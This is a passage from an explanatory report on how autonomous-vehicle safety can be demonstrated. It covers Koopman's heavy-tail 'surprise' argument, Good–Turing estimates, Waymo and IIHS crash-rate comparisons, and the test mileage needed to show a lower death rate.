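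The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after release than on strict tests with fixed pass marks. This approach can cover events that no list contains, but it makes the result depend more on the judgement of the manufacturer and the assessor. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

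More detailed guidance may follow. In October 2026 NHTSA sent the UN working group a list of possible chapters, including work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). All three had featured in Waymo's incidents over the preceding year.

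## How many triggering events remain unseen

Scenario lists and simulators mostly cover events that somebody has thought of. Nobody can count the events that remain, but engineers can use test drives to estimate how often a car will meet a new kind of event. They can then judge how much further testing would help. Two cars can have the same number of unsafe surprises in testing, yet fixing the causes can make one car safe and leave the other almost as dangerous as before.

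### Koopman's two worlds

Koopman made this argument in his 2018 talk, using "surprise" to mean an event the developers didn't think of. Suppose a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles on average. Its developers test it for a billion miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and fix every problem they find. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

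| | Short-tail world | Heavy-tail world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average occurrences of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that occur at least once | Over 99.99% | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, very probably | 1.01 million miles |

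If surprises are independent and a given kind of surprise occurs m times on average in a test of this length, the probability that it doesn't occur at all is e^(−m). In the short-tail world, this probability is 0.005% for each kind, so the test will very probably reveal all 100 kinds. In the heavy-tail world, it is 99% for each kind, so the developers find and fix about 995 kinds and about 99,005 remain.

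Halving the surprise rate in the heavy-tail world would take about 69 billion miles of driving (100 billion × ln 2). By comparison, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner but also encounter the surprises sooner. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) noted as a consequence of Koopman's argument that very rare events become visible when a company goes into production with ten times as many cars.

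Real roads may combine a few relatively frequent kinds of surprise with many rare ones. Suppose that half of all surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once every 100 million miles on average, and half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing and fixing would double the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 2 million, but the next billion would add only about 1%, so rapid early progress doesn't show that progress will continue. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that, for this reason, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

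### The surprise rate

Software engineers decide whether a program is ready for release by counting the new bugs they find each week and estimating from the trend how many they would find if they kept testing. Koopman's blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) applies this method, called software reliability growth modelling, to self-driving cars. Developers count the surprises and divide by the distance or time driven.

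Ordinary bugs, where the software fails to do what its developers specified, don't count as surprises, so developers have to analyse each disengagement or near miss before counting it.

The two worlds start with the same surprise rate, but the rates diverge as the developers make fixes. The table shows the expected number of surprises if the developers fix each kind as soon as it occurs.

| Test distance | Short-tail world | Heavy-tail world |
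|---|---|---|
| First 100 million miles | 63 | 100 |
| Second 100 million miles | 23 | 100 |
| Third 100 million miles | 9 | 100 |

The latest rate also gives a rough forecast for deployment. If surprises still occur every hour in testing, they will probably occur about as often at first with passengers on board. If none has occurred in T miles, the true rate is below about 3/T per mile, with 95% confidence. *Surprise Metrics* states that the rate will probably never reach zero, so a company has to decide what rate is acceptable.

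### The Good–Turing estimate

Engineers can also distinguish the two worlds by looking at which surprises repeat. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of surprises so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

P(next surprise is a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

The next surprise is new if its kind hasn't occurred yet. A kind that occurs m times on average in a test of this length has probability e^(−m) of not occurring and m × e^(−m) of occurring exactly once. Summing m × e^(−m) over all kinds gives the expected N₁, and summing m gives the expected N. Dividing the expected N₁ by the expected N gives the probability that the next surprise is new, because it multiplies each kind's share of surprises by its chance of still being unseen and adds up the results.

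For Koopman's two worlds after a billion miles, the calculation is as follows.

- Short tail: N₁ is 100 × 10 × e^(−10), or about 0.045. Divided by 1,000 surprises, this gives about 0.00005.
- Heavy tail: N₁ is 100,000 × 0.01 × e^(−0.01), or about 990. Divided by 1,000, this gives 0.99.

In a real test N₁ is a whole number, so in the short-tail world it would almost certainly be zero. An estimate of zero means that new kinds are rare, but some may still remain unseen.

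Distinguishing these two worlds takes far fewer than a billion miles. After 30 surprises, or about 30 million miles, the chance that at least one kind of surprise has occurred twice is 99% in the short-tail world and 0.4% in the heavy-tail world. In the mixed example, the estimated share of surprises that will be new is about 0.5 after a billion miles, which is correct.

Once a fix works, the same kind of event no longer causes a failure, so developers who count only failures would record each kind exactly once, whether many or few kinds remain unseen. They have to keep counting encounters with events the software already handles, or run all the recordings through the same old version of the software.

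The Good–Turing estimate also ignores severity, so a kind of event that kills someone counts the same as one that causes a near miss. Developers can calculate a separate estimate for severe surprises, but they will have fewer to count.

### Where the estimates break down

The result depends heavily on how broadly engineers define a kind of event. If they sort 100 surprising events into broad categories and two of those categories contain only one event each, the estimate is 2%. If they describe the same events in more detail, 60 may be the only one of their kind, and the estimate rises to 60%. In 2026, Waymo's cars passed signs closing a ramp, drove between cones and tried to overtake a rolling police roadblock. These events are all the same kind if engineers label them "closed lane", but if each gets its own label, the roadblock is a kind that occurred only once.

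It would be useful to treat two events as the same kind if the same fix works for both, but engineers can't be sure that it does until they have tried it. Waymo's cars, for example, entered closed lanes again after the company's June remedy.

Both methods also assume that future driving resembles the test driving. A software update can create a weakness that earlier driving could not have revealed, as Waymo's August 2025 release did in handling stopped school buses. Expanding to a new city changes how often each event occurs and adds local ones. New kinds of objects also appear on the roads, as e-scooters did. According to *Surprise Metrics*, a rising surprise rate can therefore mean either that the system has become worse or that its surroundings have changed.

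Surprises must also be independent, so a power cut that stalls hundreds of cars should count as one event.

The hardest problem is surprises that nobody notices. If developers miss half the surprises of every kind at random, the test is as informative as one with half the mileage. But they may miss some kinds entirely, such as a car smoothly entering an empty closed lane. Those kinds never enter N or N₁, so the estimate can fall to zero while they continue to occur. *Surprise Metrics* therefore recommends investigating unexpected behaviour even when it appears harmless.

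### Has anyone measured the tail?

Koopman does not base his argument on a measured distribution. On a 2018 slide, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In his 2026 essay on edge cases, he writes that the tail "might be" so heavy that catching enough rare events is impractical, but he gives no fleet data on its shape.

Waymo publishes a list of its crashes, sorted into 11 types by how the collision happened, such as at an intersection or from behind. These types don't identify what triggered the crash, and the list omits surprises that caused no collision. The SearchAD dataset shows how often 90 rare classes appear in recorded driving, but people chose the classes in advance, so it can't show how many others exist.

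A company could use its own records to measure the tail of rare triggering events. It would list each event's kind, location and software version, along with the miles driven under each version. It could then publish how many kinds occurred once, twice and so on. Outsiders could calculate the Good–Turing estimate from these counts without learning what the events were, but they would have to trust how the company sorted the events into kinds.

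### Fewer crashes despite the surprises

The main objection to the heavy-tail argument is that a car can keep encountering new situations and still crash less than people do. Waymo argues that its cars regularly face challenging situations because they drive millions of miles a week. If the cars couldn't handle many of these situations, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers.

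The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The insurance institute IIHS has submitted a separate study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), to a journal. Waymo also updates its figures online, using methods from its published papers.

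| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82% | 77 to 88% |
| | | Airbag deployment | 86% | 80 to 93% |
| | | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78 to 100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60 to 75% |
| | | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68 to 89% |
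| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| | | Airbag deployment | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| | | Serious or fatal injury | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The last three intervals were calculated from Waymo's crash counts, treating the human rates as exact. The three comparisons cover many of the same miles, so they are not independent.

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the human crash rate for where and when Waymo's cars drive. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to six times the average, depending on the outcome and the day. Waymo drives more than the average person at those hours and in dense areas. Human drivers with the same mix of places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. The adjustment increases Waymo's measured advantage, but most of that advantage would remain without it. With the largest factor, an 82% reduction against the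 adjusted rate is a 69% reduction against the unadjusted one.

Robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that human drivers rarely report. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and kept only those where a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with about 203 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, which partly explains their lower injury rate.

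The average harm from a surprise matters as much as the number of surprises, which weakens the conclusion one might draw from Koopman's example. Waymo reports that human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where its cars operate. A car that had one surprise per million miles, and injured someone every time, would still have 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers if it had no others. But if every surprise caused a serious or fatal injury, the car would have nearly five times as many such crashes as human drivers, who are involved in only 0.21 per million miles.

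### Miles needed to prove a lower death rate

Fatal crashes are much rarer than injuries. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the stopping rule from ISO 21448 for a test without any hazardous events:

τ = −ln(α) / A

Here τ is the distance to drive, A is the highest acceptable rate of events, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is exactly A. Such a system would drive the distance τ without an event with probability e^(−Aτ), and the rule sets this probability equal to α.

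According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. With A at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles and α at 5%, the test needs about 272 million miles without a death. A stricter example in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) has a limit of 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles and a safety factor of 2, which raises the required distance to 844 million miles.

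If a hazardous event occurs before a test ends, the developers can't extend the test, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. They need a new test, and may have to change the system first if the event was severe. The required distance also grows when the improvement over human drivers is small. If the system's true death rate were a fifth below the human rate, a test would need about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement.

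Engineers debated such calculations long before robotaxis. The research organisation RAND made a well-known one for self-driving cars. In an email exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that RAND had ignored earlier aerospace work by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, Koopman called RAND's paper dated and said later work had explored the limits of such calculations.

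The distance needed also depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a crash between two cars counts twice. By this measure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

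By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost twice the 136 million miles, but the stopping rule applies only if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and its figures imply three in all. At the human rate from the IIHS study, a fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven. If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, but if all three were, it easily could. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that fatal crashes are still too rare for direct comparison.

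### Past averages after a change

A low crash rate also describes only the cars, software and streets that produced it. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change or expansion of the service area can make past data less useful for predicting future safety. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

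Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for measuring Waymo's effect on safety so far, but the combined figures can hide a dangerous release. The release that made cars drive off from stopped school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. Over those 18 million miles, a release with three times the human rate of fatal crashes would have had a 30% chance of causing none.

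The comparisons also cover only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026, and the cities in Waymo's data get little snow.

Koopman also argues that lowering total harm is not enough. In his thought experiment, autonomous cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept this, despite the fewer deaths. Crash statistics also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

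### How far general caution can go

A defender of robotaxis can reply that a car doesn't need a separate fix for each of 100,000 kinds of surprise. Koopman notes that people often cope with things they have never seen before by sensing that something is wrong and reducing their risk while they work out what to do. A car can do the same, and Waymo says its cars do so around people in dinosaur costumes.

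If the car recognises a share d of its surprises in time, and caution is enough to make those safe, the rate of unsafe surprises falls to (1 − d) times its original value. With d at 90%, the distance between unsafe surprises in the heavy-tail scenario rises from 1 million to 10 million miles. Developers would have to drive about 230 billion miles to achieve the same improvement by fixing one kind of surprise at a time.

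A fix may also cover more than one kind of event. If the 100,000 kinds came from only 1,000 weaknesses, each exposed by 100 kinds, a billion test miles would reveal 63% of the weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million in Koopman's calculation.

The crash data give some support to general caution. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, whereas a car that often slowed or stopped for no obvious reason should be hit from behind more often. The confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data don't establish a reduction, but they make a large increase unlikely.

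Caution works only when the car detects that something is unusual and has a safe way to respond. Cars that drove between cones didn't stop for the closed lane, and cars that waited at dark traffic lights blocked emergency crews. Developers could estimate d by withholding some events from training and measuring how often cars respond to them safely, but the estimate would apply only to similar events.
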